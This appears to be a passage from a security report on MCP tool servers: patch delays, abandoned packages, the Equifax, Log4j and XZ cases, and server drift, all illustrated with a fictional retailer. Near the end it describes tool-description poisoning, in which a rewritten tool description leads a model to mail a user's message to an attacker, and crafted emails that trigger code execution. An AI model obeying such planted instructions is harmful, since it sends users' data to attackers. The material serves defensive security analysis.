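A conventional program sends requests in a format set by its developers. If the called service renames a required field, the requests fail and someone usually notices the errors. An agent's model works from the current list of tools, so it can adapt its requests to the new interface. This can prevent an outage, but it can also turn an obvious failure into a wrong action.

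Suppose that order 4471 at the fictional retailer contains the broken kettle, at £38, and a toaster, at £57. With £5 for delivery, the customer paid £100. The finance engineers then replace the `issue_refund` tool's input for an amount in pounds with `percent`, which they describe as "Percentage of the order to refund". They mean a percentage of everything the customer paid, including delivery.

A conventional program written for the old tool still sends an amount of 38. The refund server rejects the request because the percentage is missing. Every refund fails, and an engineer probably updates the program that day.

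The model calculates from the new description that the kettle accounts for 40% of the £95 spent on goods. It sends 40, and the server refunds 40% of £100, which is £40, so the retailer overpays by £2. The customer has no reason to complain, and the server records a success. An employee asked to confirm the call would see a plausible percentage. Both sides interpreted the description reasonably, so this would be an interaction failure of the kind Tang and colleagues studied. If the server's reply includes the amount, the model may detect the discrepancy, but only after the refund has been made.

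A model can also be the safer caller. If the engineers had kept the name `amount` but changed its unit from pounds to pence, the conventional program would still have sent 38, and the customer would have received 38p with no error reported. A model using the updated description would probably have sent the correct value, 3800. Conventional programs are vulnerable when an input's meaning changes but its form doesn't. Models can often handle such a change if the description is clear, but they are more exposed to ambiguous wording.

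A human developer could misread `percent` in the same way, but would do so once, in code that colleagues could review and test before release. A model interprets the description again for each request, and its interpretation may vary.

The refund case is hypothetical, and the nearest measurements come from services that host AI models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Users often identified the cases where a model produced bad output.

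Some of that gap may be due to how new the services were. About 46% of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The incidents also predate MCP. Still, the results support the concern that a monitor counting errors and delays would miss a £40 refund that should have been £38.

In the refund example, the finance engineers' tests would pass because the server does what they intended. The agent team has changed nothing, so it has no obvious reason to run its own tests. The mistake might be noticed only when someone compares refunds with the original complaints. The finance engineers could easily fix it by adding "including delivery" to the description. But they can't see the reasoning that led the model to choose 40, which is in the agent team's records if anyone kept it.

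## Why did known flaws stay unpatched in earlier software supply chains?

The retailer's finance engineers could correct a misleading tool description in minutes once they knew about it, but repairing a flaw in widely used software involves many more people. Someone has to write the fix, and then everyone who runs the software has to learn of the fix, find their copies and update them. In two of the best-documented cases, the Equifax breach of 2017 and the Log4j flaw of 2021, volunteers wrote the fix promptly and most of the problems arose in the later steps.

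### Varian's model of shared effort

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) modelled a system whose reliability depends on the effort of several people. Each person chooses the effort *x* that maximises P(F) × *v* − *c* × *x*, where P(F) is the probability that the system works given the combined effort F, *v* is the value that person gains if it works, and *c* is their cost per unit of effort.

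Individual efforts can combine in three ways. The combined effort, F, is the sum of everyone's work in the total effort case, the largest single contribution in the best shot case, and the smallest in the weakest link case. Varian illustrates these cases with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the work of all its builders. If there are several walls, only the highest matters. If a wall is uneven, its lowest point determines how well it protects the city.

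Suppose a working system is worth £16,000 to firm A and £9,000 to firm B, and a day's work costs either firm £1,000. The probability that the system works is F/(F + 1), where F is the number of effective days of work, so one day gives 50%, two give 67%, three give 75% and four give 80%. On its own, A would stop after three days, because a fourth would add only 5 percentage points, worth £800 to A. B would stop after two.

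| How efforts combine | A's work | B's work | Chance the system works | Best result for both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3 days | None | 75% | 4 days in total, 80% |
| Best shot | 3 days | None | 75% | 4 days by one firm, 80% |
| Weakest link | 2 days | 2 days | 67% | About 2.5 days each, 72% |

Under total effort, B free rides, doing nothing because A has already done more than B would pay for. A fourth day of work would be worth £1,250 to the two firms together, but neither will spend £1,000 on it alone. Varian expects the same pattern under best shot, where the firm with the most to gain for its money does the work. With these numbers, though, B could end up doing the work instead, because if B has already done two days, A does better by relying on B's work than by starting its own.

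In the weakest-link case, a third day from A would be wasted because B's two days set the limit. The table shows the best stable outcome, but others are worse. If each firm expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to start. In Varian's analysis, the worse outcomes disappear if one party acts first and the other can see what it did.

A shared library, code that many programs include, is mostly a case of total effort or best shot. Everyone who reads the code adds to the chance of finding an unknown flaw, and one good repair then serves all users. An agent with many tool servers is closer to a case of weakest link, because an attacker may need only one careless owner. Installing a library's fix across a company is also closer to weakest link, since one missed copy can be enough for an attacker.

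Adding owners therefore helps a shared library, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom the work takes little effort, but hurts a set of servers, because the group is also more likely to include someone for whom it takes a lot. If the effort and benefits are the same for every owner, the number of owners doesn't affect reliability in either case. By this reasoning, the retailer is weakened less by the number of owners than by having a volunteer owner with little to gain from its safety and a database server with no owner.

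The model is a better fit for an attacker who can choose a target than for accidental faults, where even a well-maintained extra server adds some risk. It also assumes that people know which work is theirs and then decide how much of it to do, an assumption that did not hold at Equifax.

### The warning that missed its reader at Equifax

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on 148 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source framework for building websites, two months after a fix became available.

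Congressional investigators later traced how Equifax handled the warning. Apache announced the Struts flaw on March 7, and the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax the next day. On March 9, Equifax's security team emailed the alert to more than 400 employees, telling those responsible for Struts to install the fix within 48 hours. A developer who knew that the company used Struts was not on the mailing list. The developer's manager was on the list but did not pass the message on. Security staff also scanned for vulnerable copies but missed the one in the online portal where consumers disputed their credit records. The attackers entered through that portal in May.

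Equifax had a device for inspecting the portal's encrypted traffic, which might have exposed the theft early, but the digital certificate it needed had expired. Equifax took 19 months to renew the certificate, and when staff did so in late July, they quickly noticed suspicious traffic. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) lists more than 300 expired certificates at Equifax, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains.

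Equifax and the House Oversight Committee's investigators disagreed about the cause. The company dismissed a senior manager for not forwarding the email, and its former chief executive blamed one person's error and the faulty scan. The investigators objected that nobody had told the manager to forward it. In their staff report, which the committee's Republicans released after a 14-month inquiry, they concluded that Equifax's IT management lacked clear lines of authority, which left an "execution gap" between the people who wrote policy and those who ran the systems. They also blamed rapid growth and old, custom-built software.

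The investigators' explanation is more convincing. Equifax relied on each of 400 recipients to recognise their own software in a general notice, and it could not tell those who failed to do so from those who had nothing to patch. A better manager might have forwarded this email, but a later notice could have been missed in the same way.

However, Equifax's failure to patch is hard to attribute to divided ownership between companies. Equifax owned the portal and the certificate and employed the security team, yet it still didn't install a free fix.

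### Finding every copy of Log4j

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. A flaw that became known in 2021 let attackers run code on a machine if they could get a specially written message into a program's log. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes what followed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, based it on contact with nearly 80 organisations and individuals.

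On November 24, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the volunteers who maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation. They added a fix to the source code on December 5 and planned to release it later. On December 9, a Chinese security firm posted about the flaw, and reports of attacks appeared on Twitter. Apache released the fix the next day, 16 days after the first report. Researchers then found further flaws, and Apache published three more versions before the end of the month. Some organisations had to upgrade again when they had barely finished the previous upgrade.

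Before organizations could patch the Log4j flaw, they had to find the software. Apache kept no list of Log4j's users, which is normal for open-source projects. Developers had built it into thousands of other components, which other companies had built into products, so a business could be running Log4j without having chosen it. Common scanning methods often missed these buried copies. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw, about as much as 16 people working full time for a year.

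A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, which should make vulnerable ones easy to find. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j with them. The SBOMs described components inconsistently and sometimes left out version numbers. Meanwhile, the US cybersecurity agency CISA built a public list of affected products with help from outside researchers and vendors.

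Customers who found Log4j in a vendor's product often had to wait for the vendor to fix it. Some deleted the vulnerable file themselves, blocked suspicious traffic or took the machine off the network. The retailer's agent team could search its copy of the document converter for a flawed component, but it could only ask the ticketing and mail vendors whether their servers contained one.

More resources for Log4j's maintainers might have prevented the flaw. It came from a feature that an outside contributor submitted in 2013, and the board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have caught it. The volunteer maintainers had no resources for such a review. But even if someone had found the flaw a few years earlier, users would still have had to search for every copy of Log4j.

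The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had people ready to act, but few were in that position. Fear of penalties may also have helped. The board heard anecdotal reports that a Federal Trade Commission warning had prompted many companies to act.

Attackers did less damage than many experts had expected. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, yet by July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The board also found no authoritative count of successful attacks, and many organisations had not collected the data. It is therefore hard to say how much of the emergency work prevented harm.

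The board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Later download figures gave that forecast some support. Sonatype, which runs the main public repository for Java packages, reported in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, although a safe version had been available for free for more than two years. The figure doesn't measure how many running systems were vulnerable.

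### Abandoned packages on npm

Apache's volunteers were still there to fix Struts and Log4j, but many packages have no such group. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues measured how often maintainers abandon packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and what the projects that rely on those packages do next.

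The researchers studied 28,100 widely used packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers announced it, for instance by archiving the repository, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. Although this strict definition misses packages that fade slowly, 4,108 packages, or 15%, met it within six years. The abandoned packages had been about as popular as those that survived, so choosing a popular package would have offered little protection.

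To see how users reacted, Miller and colleagues followed a sample of 2,288 projects that depended directly on an abandoned package and were still active. They compared these with projects that needed to install an ordinary update or a security patch.

| Event | Projects that responded by September 2023 | Average delay among those that responded |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | 18% removed the package | 13.5 months |
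| Ordinary update | 17% installed it | 10.5 months |
| Security patch | 44% installed it | 8.5 months |

The figures for updates and patches cover only projects that had to install them by hand. Many npm projects accept compatible new versions automatically, which installed the fix in 70% of the cases where a project needed a security patch. No similar setting exists for abandoned packages, because someone has to choose a replacement and adapt the code to it.

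Dependent projects removed packages with an explicit notice at 1.58 times the rate of packages that had gone quiet (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). The researchers controlled for factors including the age, size and activity of the dependent projects. But a maintainer who posts a notice may also recommend a replacement, which would make removal easier, so the notice itself may not account for the whole difference.

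Projects with basic governance documents, such as contribution guidelines and a code of conduct, were also more likely to act, as were those that kept their other dependencies up to date. Neither the number of maintainers nor having contributors from companies had a clear effect. This suggests that a project's habits matter more than its number of maintainers, though the study may have been too small to detect modest effects.

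Warning users directly might have been feasible, since the researchers estimate that each abandoned package had an average of only 19 active projects depending on it directly. But departing maintainers had no good way to identify those projects, because GitHub's list of dependents mixes them with inactive projects and with projects that use the package only through another one. Log4j's maintainers had the same problem on a much larger scale.

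Keeping an abandoned package can be reasonable, because it may work for years without changes. *Designing Abandabot* reports interviews with 22 open-source maintainers about when abandonment matters. Their answers depended on how deeply the package was built into the project, how important its function was, whether alternatives existed, and whether there were outside pressures. By those criteria, the retailer should worry more about its archived database server, which can read every past order, than about an abandoned package that formats dates.

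Volunteer maintainers often do respond to bug reports. *What About Our Bug?* examined 30,340 reports for 500 of the most depended-upon npm packages and found a median project responsiveness of 70%. These packages are among the most visible on npm, so maintainers of obscure ones may respond less often.

### Trust passed to the wrong person

An active maintainer carried out the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems. The project's original maintainer was an unpaid volunteer who was struggling to keep up, and several online accounts pressed him to accept help. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in two releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were unusually slow and found the backdoor before most stable Linux distributions had adopted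 either release.

*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recounts how, in 2018, maintenance of the npm package event-stream passed to a developer who then added code to steal cryptocurrency. Nobody else involved in the handover knew that the developer was malicious.

Updating quickly would have protected Equifax, but in these two cases it put people at risk. The automatic updates that deliver most npm security patches can deliver a malicious release just as quickly. A package ownership record would not have helped either, because it would have correctly listed the new maintainer.

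### Whose job was it?

These cases are easier to compare by task than by product, because in a single incident one owner can do their task well while another task has no owner.

| Task | Who owned it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the Struts and Log4j fixes | Apache's volunteers | They released fixes promptly |
| Getting the Struts fix onto Equifax's portal | Equifax, but the responsible person is disputed | Nobody installed it |
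| Tracking where Log4j ran | Each organisation for its own systems; nobody overall | Few organisations could search quickly |
| Maintaining the abandoned npm packages | Nobody | Fixes stopped |
| Replacing those packages | The maintainers of each dependent project | Most kept them |
| Choosing a new maintainer for XZ Utils | One volunteer | An attacker gained control |

The abandoned packages are the clearest example of software without an owner. The projects that depended on them did have owners, who either didn't know about the abandonment or decided that other work mattered more. These two problems need different responses. Someone could take over an abandoned package or announce its end, but project owners who have already seen the notice need time and a reason to act.

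The Equifax portal is an intermediate case. Equifax was plainly responsible for it but never gave a specific person a specific instruction to patch it. The retailer's mail server could fail in the same way. If its vendor warned customers to replace their OAuth tokens, the notice might go to the support manager who signed the contract, while only the IT department could replace the token. The old token would then still work, even though the table of owners was correct.

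## How long do flaws in tool servers stay unpatched?

A repair to a tool server helps only when it reaches the copy that an agent is running. Suppose a security researcher finds that a specially written attachment can make the fictional retailer's document converter read unrelated files. Because the converter is a local package, a repair must go through several steps before it reaches the retailer's copy.

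| Step | Who has to act | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | The finder | The maintainer has no private contact address |
| Repair the code | The maintainer | The maintainer is busy, has left or disputes the flaw |
| Release a package | Whoever can publish to npm or a similar registry | The repair sits unreleased in the source code |
| Update the registry entry | The entry's publisher, then any marketplace that copied it | The entry still names the old version |
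| Update the forks | The owner of each fork | The owner never hears of the repair, or has rewritten the same code |
| Install the new version | The agent team | The team is holding the package at an old version, or doesn't know that it uses it |
| Restart the server | Whoever runs the host | The old program is still running in memory |

Log4j's volunteers had a fix in their source code five days before they released it, so even consecutive steps in patching can be days apart. Registry entries also go stale. Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that the company OX Security looked up 5,095 hostnames from three public registries and found that more than 2% no longer existed.

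Forks of open-source servers are common. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) describes these servers as "routinely cloned and deployed". A fork gets a repair only when its owner merges the change. The retailer's converter isn't a fork, so a repair to it wouldn't need that merge.

Remote hosting removes most of the steps, but only if the operator also owns the code. If the ticketing vendor's server had a similar flaw, the vendor's engineers would fix the code and restart the service, and the retailer would have nothing to install. A company that hosts someone else's open-source server still has to wait for a release, install it and restart the server.

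### Fifty-three flaws in 45 servers

The best figures on repair times come from Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. In February 2026, they searched the US government's National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" and found 116 entries, 35 of which concerned open-source MCP servers. They also searched the security advisories and issue lists of 100 highly ranked server projects on GitHub and found 18 more flaws, for a total of 53 in 45 servers. About half of the flaws let an attacker run commands on the server's machine.

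Shi and colleagues measured how long each flaw stayed open, from the earliest public report to the commit that repaired it. By the end of data collection, maintainers had repaired 41 flaws, taking 37.3 days on average. The other 12 had been open for an average of 92.3 days, which is a minimum because they were still unrepaired.

| Maintainers' response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
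| Repaired as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Replied but did not repair | 9 | 17.0% |
| Did not reply | 3 | 5.7% |

Nine of the 12 unrepaired flaws had a maintainer who answered. In this sample, absent owners explain less of the delay than owners who answered but didn't fix the flaw. Absent owners are probably more common elsewhere, because Shi and colleagues studied popular projects and flaws that someone had already reported.

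On average, the repairs changed 203.6 lines of code in 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. A few big commits can raise an average like this, and a commit may include unrelated changes, but a casual contributor probably couldn't have fixed many of these flaws by changing one line.

Four of the 41 repairs (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable. One server converts web pages to text, and an attacker could use it to request pages from the operator's private network. A contributor added a check on the requested address, but another user then pointed out that the check had the same gaps as in the project it came from. An agent team that installed this version would have reasonably believed it was safe.

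Shi and colleagues call the response slow, but they give no repair times for comparable software outside MCP. They also don't record how many owners each deployment had, so their figures can't show that divided ownership caused the delays.

Even the number of known flaws depends on how researchers filter the records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched for flaws disclosed up to the same month and started with 119 records. In most of them, "MCP" meant something else, such as chip packaging. The paper kept 24 flaws, only 11 of which were in servers. The rest were in clients or in software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. Shi and colleagues started with almost the same number of records but counted about three times as many server flaws.

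While a team waits for a repair, it can rewrite tool descriptions to warn the model about risky inputs and have the model check each call before sending it. Shi and colleagues tested these measures with 792 attack prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o. At least one attack succeeded in 63.9% of cases without a defence, and in 0.13% with both measures. GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer ones may behave differently. The flaw also remains in the server, so a caller that ignores the description can still exploit it.

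### Reaching the maintainers

In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 remote servers on the public internet and identified 68 reportable flaws. When he wrote, 19 were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo, which gives maintainers time to fix flaws before attackers learn the details. He had not yet published repair times.

Most of the servers belonged to individual developers. Many had no security contact and no instructions for reporting a flaw, so Padilla posted a notice in the project's public issue list when GitHub's private reporting was unavailable. Some developers repaired the flaw within 24 hours. Others didn't answer for weeks, and a few had abandoned their code while the server stayed online. Remote hosting reduces the steps needed to get a repair to users, but the abandoned servers had nobody to make one.

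Many more flaws probably remain unreported. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe a search of more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories by the security company Trend Micro. An AI agent flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent running a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 93.

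Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories, or 4%, contain an exploitable flaw. This is a mistake, because they apply a share of the flagged findings to repositories. Applying the 4% to the 15,000 findings gives about 610 flaws, some of which would be in the same repository. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the last agent rejected.

The false alarms matter too. If the researchers had sent every sampled finding to a maintainer, about 24 in 25 reports would not have described a confirmed flaw. Newer models would probably raise fewer false alarms, but a volunteer maintainer who has read twenty worthless reports has less reason to open the next one.

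### Abandoned and vanishing servers

The main source on abandoned projects in the early ecosystem is *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 16,950 server listings collected from six online directories between July and September 2025. More than half were placeholders, inactive forks or projects without working code. Of the remaining 8,060, developers had updated 40.9% in the previous 90 days and another 37.2% in the previous year. The other 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year.

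That last figure is poor evidence that people wrote MCP servers and then abandoned them. MCP became public in November 2024, so a project that had been idle for over a year by September 2025 had received its last change before then. Some of these projects may be older programs that a directory listed as servers, or the dates may be wrong. It is safer to conclude that about three fifths of the servers had gone at least three months without an update, at a time when the protocol was less than a year old. A small, finished server may not need updates, and all of these figures are now more than a year out of date.

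Padilla's scans suggest that remote servers come and go much faster. Of the 464 servers he confirmed on July 21, 2026, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. He attributes most of this to temporary hosting, such as test deployments, developers' laptops and free services that restart.

The scans may account for part of it, because they may have missed some servers that were still running. Their results had varied widely between July 18 and July 21, when the number of confirmed servers jumped from 140 to 464 although the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%.

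A server that disappears isn't necessarily fixed. Its owner may bring it back at another address with the same flaw, and whoever found the flaw may have nobody to notify and nothing to retest. Servers that Padilla rated critical also disappeared less often (9 of 41, or 22%). He thinks this is because people use them for real work, which is plausible but untested. If he is right, the servers that disappear are mostly the ones that mattered least.

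### Ten servers that need the same repair

Sometimes many servers need the same fix at once. He and colleagues describe a flaw in MCP's TypeScript SDK that could let a malicious web page reach a server on the user's machine. Each server built on the SDK also needed the fix. A deployment still has such a flaw until the slowest server owner has applied the fix, as in Varian's weakest-link case.

Suppose an agent uses ten affected servers, and each owner's repair time is independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of 37.3 days. "Exponentially distributed" means that the chance of a repair tomorrow is the same however long the flaw has been open.

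The first of the ten repairs arrives after an average of 37.3/10 days, or 3.7. With nine left, the next takes another 37.3/9 days, or 4.1. The waits get longer as fewer owners remain, and the last repair alone takes a further 37.3 days. The average time until all ten are finished is therefore

37.3 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 37.3 × 2.93 ≈ 109 days.

The chance that a given server has been fixed by day 30 is 1 − e^(−30/37.3), or about 55%. The chance that all ten have been fixed by then is that number to the tenth power, or about 0.3%.

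This is optimistic, because the 37.3-day average covers only the 41 flaws that maintainers repaired. It leaves out the 12 that were still open, which had already lasted much longer. Under the exponential assumption, the standard correction divides the total time that all 53 flaws were open by the number of repairs, which gives (41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3)/41, or about 64 days.

| Assumption | Average for one server | Average for the last of ten | All ten repaired by day 30 |
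|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owners, repaired flaws only | 37 days | 109 days | 0.3% |
| Independent owners, counting unrepaired flaws | 64 days | 188 days | 0.005% |
| All ten repaired at the same moment, repaired flaws only | 37 days | 37 days | 55% |

The last row shows the case where the owners' repair times are not independent at all. Real owners fall between that case and full independence. One vendor may run several of the servers, and owners who hear about a flaw on the same day may start work at the same time. Under the Model Context Protocol's security policy, maintainers who receive a report about one official SDK check whether the others have the same flaw, so that they can publish repairs together. Coordination like this should bring the last repair closer to the average. A shared dependency can also delay everyone, since even ten owners who act promptly can do little until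 the SDK's maintainers release a repair.

The exponential assumption is also doubtful. Padilla met developers who made repairs within a day and others who had left for good, a wider spread than the formula allows. This spread would usually delay the last repair even further. Shi and colleagues give only averages, so readers cannot check the shape of the distribution.

None of this proves that one owner would be faster. A single team with ten servers might repair them one after another and finish no sooner, though it would know how many were left. The times here are also measured only to the commit, so they exclude the steps from release to restart. The formula gives an average of 91 days for the retailer's six servers, but nobody would repair the database server, so the retailer might never have all six repaired.

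### Pynt's 92%

A widely repeated estimate suggests that risk rises steeply with the number of servers. The security company Pynt (2025) examined 281 MCP setups and reported that 72% could take a sensitive action, such as changing files, and 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, such as email or web pages. Nine percent did both, which Pynt counts as high risk. Pynt's *State of MCP Security* estimates the risk at 36% with two servers, 52% with three and 92% with ten.

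If each server independently had a 9% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of ten was dangerous would be 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%. Pynt's figure is much higher, and *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a summary of the research, notes that the company did not disclose its formula.

The numbers reveal it, though. Pynt says that risk arises when one server's untrusted input meets another's powerful action, so the two traits needn't be in the same server. Suppose that 72% of servers have only the powerful action, 13% have only the untrusted input, 9% have both and 6% have neither. Then 78% don't accept untrusted input and 19% can't take a powerful action. The chance that a random set of *n* servers contains both traits somewhere is

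1 − 0.78^n − 0.19^n + 0.06^n.

The last term adds back the sets with neither trait, which the formula has subtracted twice.

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Only servers with both traits count | Any pairing counts, three separate groups | Any pairing counts, the 9% included in the 72% and 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 33% |
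| 5 | 71% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 75% |

The fourth column matches at every point, so Pynt almost certainly used this calculation. It may contain an error, because Pynt describes the 9% as servers that combine "both above traits", which would mean they are already part of the 72% and the 13%. In that case the figure for ten servers should be 75%.

Counting pairs makes sense because one server's output can affect the calls an agent's model makes to another. Pynt reports real setups in which a crafted email led to code running through a different tool. The 92% in the headline of VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* is the chance that ten randomly chosen servers include the ingredients for an attack, but it is easily misread as the chance that an attack occurs or succeeds. The formula also assumes that people choose servers at random, which they don't,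 and it ignores any approval step in the host.

The formula doesn't include ownership, so ten servers from one careful company would score the same as ten from strangers. Ownership does matter for the remedy. The retailer's mail server has to accept messages from anyone, and its refund server has to pay out money. Neither the mail vendor nor the finance engineers have a bug to fix, and only somebody who looks at both servers together would see a reason to separate them.

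### Two disputes over whose job a repair is

Owners also disagree about whether there is anything to repair. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described a problem with how hosts start local servers, which they do by running a command from their configuration. OX Security found products in which an outsider could influence the configuration and so choose the command. It said it had run commands on six live platforms this way.

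OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the official SDKs, for example by restricting which commands they can start. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security, Anthropic considers the launching method a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking the input. Similarly, according to the protocol's security policy, the local connection "is not a sandbox", and anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves.

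In a reply quoted by SecurityWeek, OX Security said that this "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". Those developers didn't all accept the burden either. *Ox Security Report*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, collects several of their answers. LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, assigned responsibility to application developers. The makers of FastMCP, a library for building servers, pointed to the MCP specification. The makers of the code editor Cursor replied that a user has to approve the change. Google acknowledged an issue in its command-line agent but planned no early fix.

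The security vendor ARMO disputes that starting programs from configuration files is a critical flaw. It points out that other developer tools, including Jupyter notebooks, have done this for years without anyone calling it one.

Anthropic and ARMO are right that a program for starting local servers has to start programs. Letting strangers edit the configuration, as some products did, was the more direct mistake. But OX Security has a point, because one safer default in an SDK could save hundreds of projects from each having to get the same check right. It overstates the effect when it says the change would "instantly" protect every downstream project, because each project would have to adopt the new SDK and release a version, and users would have to install it. Restricting commands can also fail, and OX Security's own list includes a product whose restrictions an attacker could bypass.

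When the report came out, three of the ten products on that list had patches, one had a warning, and OX Security had reported flaws in the other six without listing a fix. After OX Security's first report, Anthropic revised its security guidance to advise caution with local servers, according to flyingpenguin. The revision left the same people responsible for repairs.

The other dispute concerned code that Anthropic had stopped maintaining. In 2025, Trend Micro reported a flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database program. The flaw could let an attacker tamper with database queries. Anthropic had already archived the repository, which makes it read-only, and developers had copied the code widely.

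In Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, Anthropic describes such servers as "educational examples" and "not as production-ready solutions". On that view, a developer who puts an example into production becomes responsible for it. Trend Micro was concerned about the copies, which keep working and still contain the flaw after the original has closed.

The disclaimer gives fair warning to a developer who reads it before copying the code, but it is much less useful to a company that installs someone's fork a year later and may not know where the code came from. Anthropic does fix servers that it still maintains. For example, He and colleagues record critical flaws in its Git server that it corrected in a December 2025 version. If Anthropic had fixed the SQLite server too, fork owners could have merged the fix, but they would still have had to notice it and do so.

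The retailer's database server is one of these forks. Even if the original project reopened and published a fix, the notice would go to an engineer who has left the retailer.

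## How do tool servers and their permissions change after approval?

Before the fictional retailer connected its mail server, the IT department checked the vendor, the tool list and the OAuth token's scopes. All three can change later without anyone at the retailer doing anything. Server drift is a change after approval in what a server advertises, does or points to. Permission drift is a growing gap between the access a server or credential has and the access someone approved or the work needs.

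Four kinds of change can follow an approval, and at the retailer a different party could cause each one.

| What changes | Example at the retailer | Who can cause it | What the agent team would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions or code | The ticketing server's `close_ticket` tool starts emailing the customer as well | Ticketing vendor | Nothing, unless it compares old and new tool lists |
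| Network address | The mail server moves to a different hosting company | Mail vendor | Perhaps a new address in a registry |
| Who controls the server | The document converter's volunteer hands the package to a stranger | The volunteer, or anyone who gets into their account | A new version under the same name |
| Access | The order database gains a table of bank details, which the departed engineer's password can read | Database team | Nothing |

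The database example is the easiest to overlook because the agent can reach more data as the database grows, even though nobody edits the server or its password. Internal servers can also change in other ways, as when the finance engineers replaced the refund tool's amount with a percentage. The agent team can ask the finance engineers for notice of such changes, but it has no similar arrangement with the converter's volunteer.

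### How a change reaches the model

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested four hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. All four fetched the latest tool descriptions when they restarted or reconnected to a server, and none checked the new text. Restarting a host can also change the code of a local server. Many configurations start the server with `npx` and the tag "latest", which downloads the newest version from npm each time, so a restart can install code that nobody at the company using the server has reviewed.

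A new description can also change how the model uses other servers. In one test, the description of a tool for adding numbers gave the attacker's address as the real recipient of any email. The model then used a legitimate mail tool to send the user's message to the attacker, without calling the addition tool. The attack worked with most combinations of host and model, although Claude Desktop blocked some attempts. The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are old now, and Li and Gao ran each combination only five times, to show that the attack was possible rather than to measure how often it succeeds. If the converter's description changed in this way, the retailer's mail could go to an attacker, and the mail vendor would find nothing wrong with its own server.

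### A census of the official registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest study of server drift. In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the official MCP registry, which had 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records going back to September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, he compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the next version.

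| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the changes below, or another change to packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host machine or domain | 370 | 4.2% |

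Kraishan classes 40.6% of the 8,900 servers as silently changed, meaning that their identifiers stayed the same while their description or destination changed. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because he counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even a corrected typo, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had a rewritten description. The descriptions are also catalogue blurbs of at most 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that a model reads.

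The 370 servers that moved to another host are more concerning. Many of the 8,900 servers have no remote address, so more than 4.2% of remote servers must have moved. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine migrations, but the registry doesn't distinguish migrations from takeovers, and MCP has no way to notify existing users. A host application that looks up the server's name again will connect to the new address without warning, while one that saved the old address will keep calling it, even after someone else takes it over.

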